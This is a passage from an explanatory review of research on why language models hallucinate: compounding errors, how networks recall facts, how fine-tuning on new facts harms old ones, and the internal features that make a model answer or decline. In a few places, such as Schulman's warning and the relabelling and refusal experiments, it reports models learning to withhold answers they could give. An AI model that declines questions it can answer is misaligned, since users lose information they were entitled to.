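The steady exponential decay appears only if $e_t$ stays the same throughout the text. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that it doesn't. They separate a few key tokens, such as a date in a factual claim, from the rest, which grammar and the preceding text largely determine. With $k$ key tokens, their estimate is

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

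Concentrating errors in a few tokens does not by itself make an answer more likely to be correct. Suppose 90 of 1,000 tokens are key tokens with an error probability of 1.1% each, and the others are never wrong. The average is still about 0.1% per token, and the answer is still correct about 37% of the time. Long answers do better only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If an answer of 10,000 tokens also had only 90 key tokens, it too would be correct about 37% of the time.

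Arbuzov and colleagues expect this slower growth, but they do not fit their formula to any data. Their main measurement is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If key tokens made up a constant 9% of every text, accuracy would still decay exponentially.

Dependence between errors weakens LeCun's argument more clearly. Suppose that 0.1% of tokens are wrong, but they come in runs of ten because one wrong name leads to nine more wrong tokens. A new run then begins at only one token in 10,000, and about 90% of 1,000-token answers contain no mistakes. For a given share of wrong tokens, snowballing concentrates the errors in fewer answers.

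Errors can also accumulate faster than they would if they were independent. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found this when models performed repetitive tasks with predictable answers, once the length passed a threshold that was typically between 10 and 300 positions.

Models can also recover from mistakes. Arbuzov and colleagues describe corrections in the middle of an answer as routine, and Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 correct an initial mistake in a few cases. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, in which a text can move back on track. If each token has a 0.1% chance of taking the text off track and a 1% chance of bringing it back, the text has a 91% chance of being on track after 1,000 tokens. Miranda suggests testing this on systems that check their work with a program such as a proof checker, but reports no results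 yet. Recovery helps the final answer more than the text before it, because users can still read any false statement the model never withdraws.

The forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* quotes a version of the argument that does not assume independent errors. In this version, if a model's probabilities differ at all from those of real text, the probability of its output as real text falls exponentially with length, relative to typical human writing. But improbable text can be true. A model that overused one unusual adjective would produce increasingly improbable text without stating anything false.

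### Is writing one token at a time a cause?

Kalai and Vempala argue that next-token training is not itself a statistical cause of hallucination. The losses on a document's tokens add up to the loss on the whole document, so training on next tokens has the same objective as training on whole documents. Sampling one token at a time also reproduces the whole-document probabilities exactly. A model that wrote entire documents at once, with the same probabilities, would therefore make the same false statements just as often.

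Kalai and colleagues make the same point by noting that people also speak one word at a time. If a model matched the distribution of true text exactly, LeCun's $e$ would be zero at every token, however long the answer. The errors come from the model's probabilities, which can be wrong whatever order the model produces text in.

However, both papers leave out how much computation is needed. Kalai and Vempala compare writing a document token by token to writing out a book from start to finish in one pass. Any book can be written down that way, but composing one usually takes many revisions.

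A model can start a sentence that it cannot finish truthfully. After "Adam Kalai was born on", the natural continuation is a date. To avoid this, the network has to determine whether it can supply the date before it writes these words. Kalai and Vempala accept that limited computation could lead transformers to write such openings. A model that has written one is unlikely to stop and admit ignorance, because writers of ordinary text rarely break off a sentence to say that they don't know how it ends.

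Limited computation also explains why the order of tokens mattered so much in the snowballing tests. If $a$ is the answer and $r$ the reasoning, the chain rule allows either to come first:

$$P(a)\,P(r \mid a) = P(r)\,P(a \mid r)$$

A model can generate an answer $a$ before or after its reasoning $r$. Both orders describe the same distribution, so an ideal predictor could use either, but they are very different tasks for a network with a fixed number of layers. To give the right $P(a)$ for "Is 9,677 prime?", the network has to complete the whole test in one pass. To give the right $P(a \mid r)$, it only has to read the result from the steps already written. Zhang and colleagues tested the same GPT-4 model in both orders on three sets of questions. Its error rate was 83% across the three sets when it answered first, and no more than 30% on any of them when it reasoned first.

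LeCun makes a similar point in the podcast interview, and the equivalence of the two training objectives does not refute it. A language model uses the same amount of computation on every token, no matter how hard the question is, so it can use more on a hard question only by writing more tokens before it answers.

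## What goes wrong inside the network when it fails to recall a fact?

A model can get a stored fact wrong even with greedy decoding and no earlier mistake in its answer. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on their Wikipedia questions to failed recall of facts already in the weights. Their tests examine only questions and answers, so they show that recall failed but not where in the network. To locate the failure, researchers change a network's internal states while it processes a question and observe how the answer changes.

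### How a network recalls a fact

A model should complete the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". To predict this answer, the network has to move information about the subject (Beats Music) and the relation (ownership) to the last token, "by".

Meng and colleagues (2022) used a method called causal tracing to look for the states that carry the answer. As outlined in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026), it compares three runs:

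1. In the clean run, the model receives the normal prompt, and the researchers save its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which lowers the probability of the right answer.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but reset one state, at one layer and position, to its value from the clean run.

Suppose "Apple" has a probability of 60% in the clean run, 5% in the corrupted run and 40% after the researchers restore a single state. That state carries most of the information that the noise destroyed. Researchers call replacing a state this way activation patching. Causal tracing results suggested that GPT models store facts in feed-forward blocks in the middle layers.

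Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information moves through the network during recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Only attention moves information between positions, so they blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier tokens across several neighbouring layers. They tested the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model had completed correctly. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45% at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

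By then, the subject's representation has changed considerably. Geva and colleagues read it with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state into scores for every token as if it were the final state. In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens at the subject's last token also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, compared with 4% for the average of the subject's embeddings in GPT-2. GPT-2's top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". For "Sukarno", the first president of Indonesia, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so this stage can bring in wrong candidates along with right ones.

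The researchers call the stage that adds these attributes enrichment. To find which parts of the network add them, they set the output of selected blocks to zero at the subject's last token. Removing ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, while removing attention cut it by less than 30%.

In the last stage, attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute that fits the relation. For 68% of the prompts given to GPT-2, the top token in at least one attention layer's update to the last position was the model's answer. Just before that update, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, out of about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so the heads do much more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute.

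Replacing the subject's later state with its early, unenriched one lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%, which shows that extraction depends on enrichment. But the account is incomplete even for these correct answers, because attention did not produce the answer this way for about a third of GPT-2's prompts. The logit lens is also only approximate, especially in early layers.

### Where a fact can be changed

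Hase and colleagues (2023) found that researchers can change a fact by editing weights in layers other than the one causal tracing indicates, and that these other layers are often the best place to edit. This casts doubt on whether causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, since editing the weights that store it should be the best way to change it.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer an explanation based on experiments with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first looked for the earliest layer after which the model no longer needed to process Merkel's name. They copied the name's state at one layer into all later layers and checked whether the model still answered "German".

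They then tested which earlier layers the model could skip. In each skipped layer, they inserted the state from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". In one example, the model still produced "German" when the computation jumped from the embedding to layer 4 and then to layer 8.

For most facts, the shortest sets of layers found this way contained multiple layers that were not all consecutive. Most facts also had at least one alternative set, usually longer and deeper in the network. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works when it changes a necessary step in this computation, whether or not the model stores the fact there.

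Other evidence also suggests that models store facts in many places. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward blocks. Geva and colleagues had already found that, in 30% of GPT-2's extractions, the weights of a single attention head linked the subject to the answer.

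How much attention and feed-forward blocks each contribute to recall also differs between model families. In Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward blocks do, according to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). An explanation of errors based on GPT models may therefore not apply to other families. Backup routes also make it unlikely that a fault in one small part of the network causes many errors, unless every route depends on that part.

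### Failed enrichment and failed extraction

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, looked for the stage at which recall fails. They gave about 80,000 prompts, such as "The capital city of France is", to three models with 6 to 7 billion weights each. For each wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to the output of the feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they assumed enrichment had worked and called the mistake an extraction error. Otherwise, they called it an enrichment error.

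| Model | Accuracy | Enrichment errors (share of all errors) | Extraction errors (share of all errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

In Llama 2 and Pythia, the right answer was therefore usually available inside the network, but attention failed to select it. GPT-J more often failed to retrieve the answer at all. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has less general knowledge than newer models, but an enrichment error could also occur when a model has stored the fact and fails to retrieve it from the subject's name.

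The shares also depend on the threshold. The top 1% of Llama 2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, so an answer in 300th place counts as retrieved. Geva and colleagues found that correct answers ranked about 1,000th on average, which is outside the top 1% of GPT-2's vocabulary, though they measured the subject's whole state rather than the output of the best single block.

A patching experiment by Yu and colleagues gave causal support for the distinction. They added noise to the subject's embeddings and kept the cases in which the model then gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. They swapped individual states between the original and noisy runs to see which ones changed the relative probability of the two answers. The influential states came mostly from lower feed-forward blocks at the subject for enrichment errors, and mostly from upper attention layers at the end of the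 prompt for extraction errors.

Random noise made the model favour the right answer over its original mistake in 55% of trials for extraction errors and 14% for enrichment errors. Both the right and wrong answers had stronger links to the subject in extraction errors than in enrichment errors, and the wrong answer had the strongest. This fits the earlier evidence that popular associations can override correct ones.

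Yu and colleagues also write that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors. But they report slightly higher entropy, meaning more uncertainty, for extraction errors (4.76, versus 4.54 for enrichment errors).

They also tried to repair both stages by fine-tuning the models to make the feed-forward blocks favour the right answer and to stop attention from favouring the wrong one. On reworded versions of Natural Questions that the models had got wrong, this corrected 6 to 9 percentage points more errors than ordinary fine-tuning. The result is consistent with their explanation, although the extra training signal could have helped for other reasons.

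### Two-step questions

Some questions require the network to recall two facts in a row. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify the performer as John Lennon and then recall that his wife was Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examined cases in which a model answered each step correctly when asked separately but failed the combined question. The study covered six Llama and Pythia models, the largest being Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers.

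Biran and colleagues checked whether the network had found John Lennon by copying its state at the end of "Imagine" into a different prompt. That prompt listed names with short descriptions, such as "Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", and the model had to describe whatever the copied state represented. They could identify the intermediate answer this way in 41 to 78% of cases, mostly in the early layers. It was often present even when the model got the combined question wrong.

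The final answer emerged later, at the last token. Biran and colleagues propose that this timing causes the errors. If the network identifies John Lennon too late, the fact about his wife may be stored only in layers that the computation has already passed.

They tested this idea by taking a state from a later layer, putting it back into an earlier layer at the same position, and running the rest of the network again. This lets the network use its early layers a second time. The procedure corrected 32 to 66% of the errors, depending on the model and the position, and about 57% for Llama 3 70B.

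These figures show how many errors could be corrected with the best choice of layers. A question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs. Some corrections may therefore be due to chance, especially since Yu and colleagues found that random noise often moved a model towards the right answer.

The direct evidence on timing is also mixed. In four of the six models, the intermediate answer appeared later, on average, in failed cases than in successful ones, but in the other two it appeared earlier. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared around layer 12 when the model failed and layer 9 when it succeeded. In Llama 2 13B, it appeared slightly earlier in the failed cases.

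Information also sometimes left the first part of the question too early. In five of the six models, Biran and colleagues detected it moving to the last token earlier in failed cases. But their test was looser for failures, where any change in the output counted. For successes, the model had to stop giving the right answer. Writing out the intermediate step avoids the timing problem, because the network can then use all its layers again to find Lennon's wife. Biran and colleagues expect this to work far better than moving states between layers.

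### Ignorance and error

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates errors on facts that a model lacks from errors on facts that it has, using Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers asked each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They assumed the model had the fact if all six answers were right and lacked it if none were. They left out questions with one to five right answers.

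They then took the questions that each model had answered correctly six times and asked that model again, with different text before each question. One version only told the model to be factual and precise. Another asked for help in the voice of an invented person. A third, which contained spelling mistakes, described a student called Bob who was taking a hard test and needed only half marks. The last began with three wrong answers to other questions. The table shows the range of error rates across the three models.

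| Text before the question | Wrong answers on TriviaQA | Wrong answers on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Request for factual answers | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Invented person asking for help | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Story about Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three wrong answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

All of these answers used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain them. When asked to be factual, Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific Ocean, although it had consistently answered "Indian Ocean" before. But the new prompts also had only one worked example instead of the original test's three, so the added text may not have caused all the errors.

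A further request for accuracy corrected 9 to 51% of the errors on facts the model had, but only 0.8 to 3.2% of those on facts it lacked. Part of this gap comes from selection, because the researchers had chosen the first group for being answered correctly under a different prompt.

Simhi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to distinguish correct answers, errors on facts the model had, and errors on facts it lacked. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The classifier reached 60 to 70% accuracy in the top layer when the prompt contained wrong answers, and about 50% with the other prompts. The states therefore contain some information about the kind of error, but the result doesn't show what that information is or whether it affects the answer.

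Another classifier read only the state at the end of the question. When the prompt contained wrong answers, the classifier could often predict whether the model would give a wrong answer about a fact it had stored. At least some of these errors therefore begin before the model writes the first token of its answer.

The errors also depended strongly on the model. Among facts that two models both had, the questions each got wrong overlapped by only 10 to 36%. If the questions themselves were the main cause, we would expect more overlap.

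A model can also make such an error with high certainty. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most probable token, and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. For each measure, they set the certainty threshold that best separated correct answers from errors, and between 10 and 40% of the errors on facts the models had were above it.

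Instruction tuning made Mistral more certain in its errors. About 20% of these errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base model, compared with at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. The larger Gemma 2 27B was as certain in its errors as Gemma 2 9B, or slightly more.

These confident errors also recurred when the prompt changed. For Llama on TriviaQA, the errors from two different prompts overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for same-sized random sets of errors. But confident errors are only a small share of all answers. If the earlier error rates carry over, a model would be confidently wrong about at most a tenth of the facts it has, and about far fewer in ordinary conversation.

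*HACK* (2025) uses the distinction to classify hallucinations by whether the model has the fact and how certain it is. A model can also have a fact without answering correctly six times. According to *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found correct answers that a model scored above every alternative but did not produce even after extensive sampling. Simhi and colleagues' test would classify such cases as ignorance, so their two groups show the extremes more clearly than the boundary between missing and unreachable facts.

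### From small models to current ones

Most of these internal experiments used models with fewer than 30 billion weights and short prompts that ended just before the answer. Geva and colleagues studied only successful recall, and Yu and colleagues judged answers by their first token. Researchers have less evidence about how the same steps work in long conversations, which contain many subjects and relations. Calderon and colleagues showed that recall still fails in much larger models, but did not show that it fails at the same stages.

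*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) studies answers that Qwen and Llama models first got right and then lost under pressure from the prompts. Intervening in the models' internal states restored none of 13 lost answers, and the opposite intervention disrupted none of 13. The study found no support for the idea that pressure suppresses the stored fact, but with so few cases it could easily have missed a real effect.

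The companies that do much of this research have also become less focused on complete explanations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now prefers work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

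Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a model may handle more two-step questions internally than the models Biran and colleagues tested, but when it fails, its written reasoning will show less about which step went wrong.

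## Does fine-tuning on new facts teach a model to make things up?

Developers turn a base model into an assistant partly by fine-tuning it on example questions and answers. The people or models that write these examples usually can't tell which facts the base model has stored. In a public lecture on 19 April 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that the resulting mismatch between the examples and the model's knowledge causes hallucinations (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*).

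### Schulman's hypothesis

The Decoder reported that Schulman pictured a model's stored facts as a graph, and fine-tuning as learning a function that works on that graph. If a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph contains the answer, "Sci-Fi", the model learns to output what it has stored. If another example asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and the graph doesn't contain the answer, "Solo", the model learns to answer without having the fact, even though the answer is true.

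Schulman added that fine-tuning can also teach a model to withhold information if an example answer declines a question the model could have answered. He predicted that small models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because they store fewer facts than ChatGPT. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had already traced miscalibration to models imitating people who have information the models lack.

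Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argued that a model fine-tuned on an answer it hasn't stored might just memorise that question and answer, which Goldberg considered harmless, or might generalise and learn to make up answers to other questions too. One reader objected that fine-tuning all the weights should let the model store the new fact, as pretraining does. Another pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which models fine-tuned on example answers hallucinated less than base models. To settle this, researchers had to find out which facts a base model had stored and then vary only the share of new facts in the fine-tuning data.

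### New facts learned slowly, old facts lost

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran this experiment on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. Their questions covered relations such as birthplaces, spouses and capitals, and the model had to answer from the knowledge stored in its weights. They collected 170 answers to each question from the base model, using ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they took one answer with greedy decoding and sampled 16 at a temperature of 0.5. They then used these answers to sort the facts into four categories.

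| Category | Base model's answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy decoding is always right | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy decoding is sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy decoding is never right, but sampling sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | Where is Benedict located? |

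About a third of the facts were Unknown. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of Unknown facts. The training and test questions shared no subjects or answers, so the model could answer the test questions only with facts it already had. A drop in test accuracy therefore meant more errors on old facts.

The model learned the known examples much faster than the Unknown ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. At that peak, removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 passes, the model answered every training question correctly, and the Unknown examples had lowered test accuracy in proportion to their share of the data. Stopping early avoids nearly all the harm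 because the model has not yet learned most of the new facts, so it doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn them.

A simple formula fitted the results well, explaining 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and Unknown examples that the model has learned. If half of the examples are Unknown, learning them all should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy with such a dataset did fall by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

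The damage was greatest when every training example came from the Unknown category.

| Training examples | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, early stop | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
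| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over Unknown facts, the model missed 44% of the questions that the base model had always answered correctly. Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the best overall accuracy, which suggests that fine-tuning can help a model recall facts it produces unreliably.

The harm also spread to relations that were not in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located could cause errors about who founded a company. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points on the untrained relations, compared with up to 14 on the trained ones. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for the idea that the model learns to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. However, they tested only one model and did not check whether it had lost the old facts or just failed to recall them.

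### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied questions that the model cannot answer. Their explanation starts from the training loss. A model that has trouble learning individual answers to unfamiliar questions can still lower its loss by learning what those answers look like as a group. Its best "blind guess" is the single distribution, $P$, that minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar examples:

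$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the training answer to question $i$. Under the cross-entropy loss, this distribution simply matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on it for any unfamiliar question.

Researchers first fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one dataset, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C, so guessing between those two gave a loss of 0.69, compared with 1.39 for guessing among all four. As the test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions moved towards the mix of answers to unfamiliar questions in its training data.

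Next, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on trivia questions. When every training question had its true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions had the answer "I don't know" instead, the model increasingly abstained as questions became less familiar. A third dataset had just as many abstentions, but on random questions, and that model abstained about equally often whether or not a question was familiar. The effect therefore depended on which questions had the abstentions. They found the same pattern when they trained with rewards instead of example answers.

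Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabelling, on a dataset in which half of the facts were Unknown. At the early stopping point, the model trained on the relabelled data answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers therefore fell from 57% to about 22% of all test questions, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. The drop in right answers is consistent with Schulman's warning that a model can learn to withhold facts it has. Further training did not lower the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

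The two papers seem to describe different mechanisms. Blind guessing explains what a model writes when it lacks an answer, but not why it would miss a fact that it used to recall every time. Gekhman's main test also could not detect a learned habit of guessing, because every model that was trained only on answers guessed when it lacked a fact, and a wrong guess scored the same whatever the training data. The effects may also arise at different times. A model can learn the general form of an answer without memorising specific facts, whereas the damage to old facts came with memorisation, which Goldberg had expected to be harmless.

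### Why new facts interfere with old ones

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of invented people. For a person who isn't in the training data, the best prediction is the overall frequency of each birthplace, employer and so on. The models made this prediction early in training. Once they began to learn facts about individuals, they also became overconfident in wrong details about unseen people, though less confident than they were about people they had seen. Overconfident guessing can therefore begin in pretraining, without Schulman's mismatch.

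The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biographies of new people. Accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data only partly solved the problem. In this setting, unlike Gekhman's, stopping early would not have protected the old facts.

Zucchet and colleagues found that the models' attention patterns changed very little during fine-tuning. They reproduced the main results in a tiny network with no attention, and concluded that learning about new people mainly corrupts the associations stored in the feed-forward blocks.

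In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated Gekhman's experiment on larger pretrained models from the Qwen and Llama families and reached a similar conclusion. They used equal numbers of known and unknown facts. As the main Qwen model learned the new facts, its accuracy on facts it already knew that were not in the fine-tuning data fell by about 15 points from its peak. Accuracy did not fall when the fine-tuning data contained only known facts. By freezing parts of the network, they then identified which weights were involved.

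| Weights that training could change | Accuracy on new training facts | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |

Kaplan and colleagues used invented facts to test three explanations for the harm. If the model were learning a habit of answering without knowledge, unknown facts should do similar harm regardless of the names they contain. If it were running out of storage space, harm should grow with the number of facts. If new facts interfered with old ones that have similar internal representations, facts with names that resemble real ones should do the most harm.

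The results favoured interference. After learning that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan, and these errors increased sharply with the number of new name-like entities. Random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no errors, even with a million new facts. This is strong evidence against a storage limit at that scale, but weaker evidence against a learned habit, because a model might learn to guess only about names that look like codes.

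The researchers also added a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model. This reduced the drop in accuracy on old facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Training a model on new facts therefore doesn't have to do much damage to what it already knows.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the harm from new facts depends on which other facts they are mixed with during fine-tuning. They continued the pretraining of a Qwen model on facts about invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They then fine-tuned it on questions, replacing all the examples for one attribute with new facts. After three passes through the data, accuracy on old facts about that attribute had fallen by more than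 half, with smaller drops on other attributes and on real-world questions. Even a few new facts did severe harm if the fine-tuning data contained no known examples of the same attribute, but accuracy fell only gradually at first when known examples remained.

In these models, learning new facts also weakened attention to the person's name. This finding is correlational, and Zucchet and colleagues saw stable attention in their smaller models. But adding a few known facts late in training restored much of both the attention and the accuracy. Since the added facts were not in the test, at least some of the old facts must still have been in the weights, and the model had failed to recall them.

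### One new fact in unrelated contexts

Training on a single passage can also affect a model's answers on other subjects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, wrote 1,320 passages, many of them fantastical, around 12 keywords. They inserted one passage at a time into a model's training data. After training on a passage that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model used "vermilion" for the colours of sand, polluted water and human skin.

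The researchers call this effect priming. They measured it by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, then averaging this ratio over prompts on the same theme. Priming was strong when the model had originally given the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000 in the passage, and weak when the probability was higher. This pattern appeared after only three presentations of a passage, one every 20 training steps. It occurred in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, both in continued pretraining on Wikipedia and in instruction tuning. Prompts on other themes, such as jobs or countries, showed much less priming.

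Sun and colleagues tested whether surprise causes priming by rewriting passages so that the text led up to the keyword more gradually. This reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Llama and Gemma. Why surprising words spread this way remains unexplained. Priming increased with memorisation in PaLM 2 but not in the other two families, so memorisation alone can't account for it. A large priming score doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer. If a keyword's probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the score is 100, but the model will still rarely choose it.

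### How much this matters in practice

These experiments used far higher concentrations of new facts than ordinary post-training data contain. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, examined 3,468 conversations written by volunteers and other contributors. They split the answers into individual claims and asked a Qwen base model with 4 billion weights several questions about each one. By their test, 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge were not new to the model.

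They then fine-tuned the model on different versions of the answers and asked it for biographies of 500 people. The table compares the original answers with two versions that leave out claims the model may not know.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Without claims the model found improbable | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
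| Without claims the model could not reliably recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Leaving out improbable claims cut unsupported statements by about a third and left the number of supported ones almost unchanged. Most of the remaining claims were still unsupported. The last version made a bigger difference, but half of the biographies became refusals. The model that rewrote the training answers could replace an answer with a refusal when too little was left, so some of the improvement probably comes from learning to abstain.

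Kaplan and colleagues found a similarly modest effect when they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 ordinary instructions. Accuracy on old facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level in any of their runs, but only 2.6 points below the base model. Developers can also reduce the problem by choosing instruction-tuning examples that match what the model learned in pretraining, as the Llama 3 team did, according to Gekhman and colleagues.

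The risk is greater when a developer uses fine-tuning to add knowledge, such as facts about a company's products or recent events. The developer then has to keep training until the model learns the new facts, and Gekhman and Kaplan found that models got worse at recalling old facts at that stage. The data may also contain only new facts of a given kind, and Dang and colleagues found that even a few examples caused severe harm in that case. A small model trained on a larger model's answers is also at risk, because many of those answers may contain facts the small model doesn't know.

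## What inside the network decides whether it answers or declines?

One of Kang and colleagues' models learned to abstain mainly on unfamiliar questions. To do this, a network needs some internal sign that a question is unfamiliar. Researchers have found such signs, and in several models they have changed whether the model answers by altering them.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for these signs in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each model on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and left out the rest.

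The network's state at the end of a name is a long list of numbers that is hard to read directly. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to break such states into simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, $d_j$, and rebuilds each state $x$ from a few of them:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $a_j$ is the activity of direction $j$. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt state and the number of active directions, so most activities are zero. Researchers call a direction a feature if the texts that activate it share a recognisable concept.

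For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. They looked for features that separated the two groups well for all four kinds of name, and found the best ones in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

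To test whether these features affect answers, the researchers used steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the network's state while it runs:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

Researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the unknown-name feature, the model declined nearly all of them, and it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name feature made the model decline only slightly less often. For example, the model normally declined a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the known-name feature was strengthened. When the researchers edited the weights so that no part of the network could write the unknown-name feature's direction, the model declined far less often.

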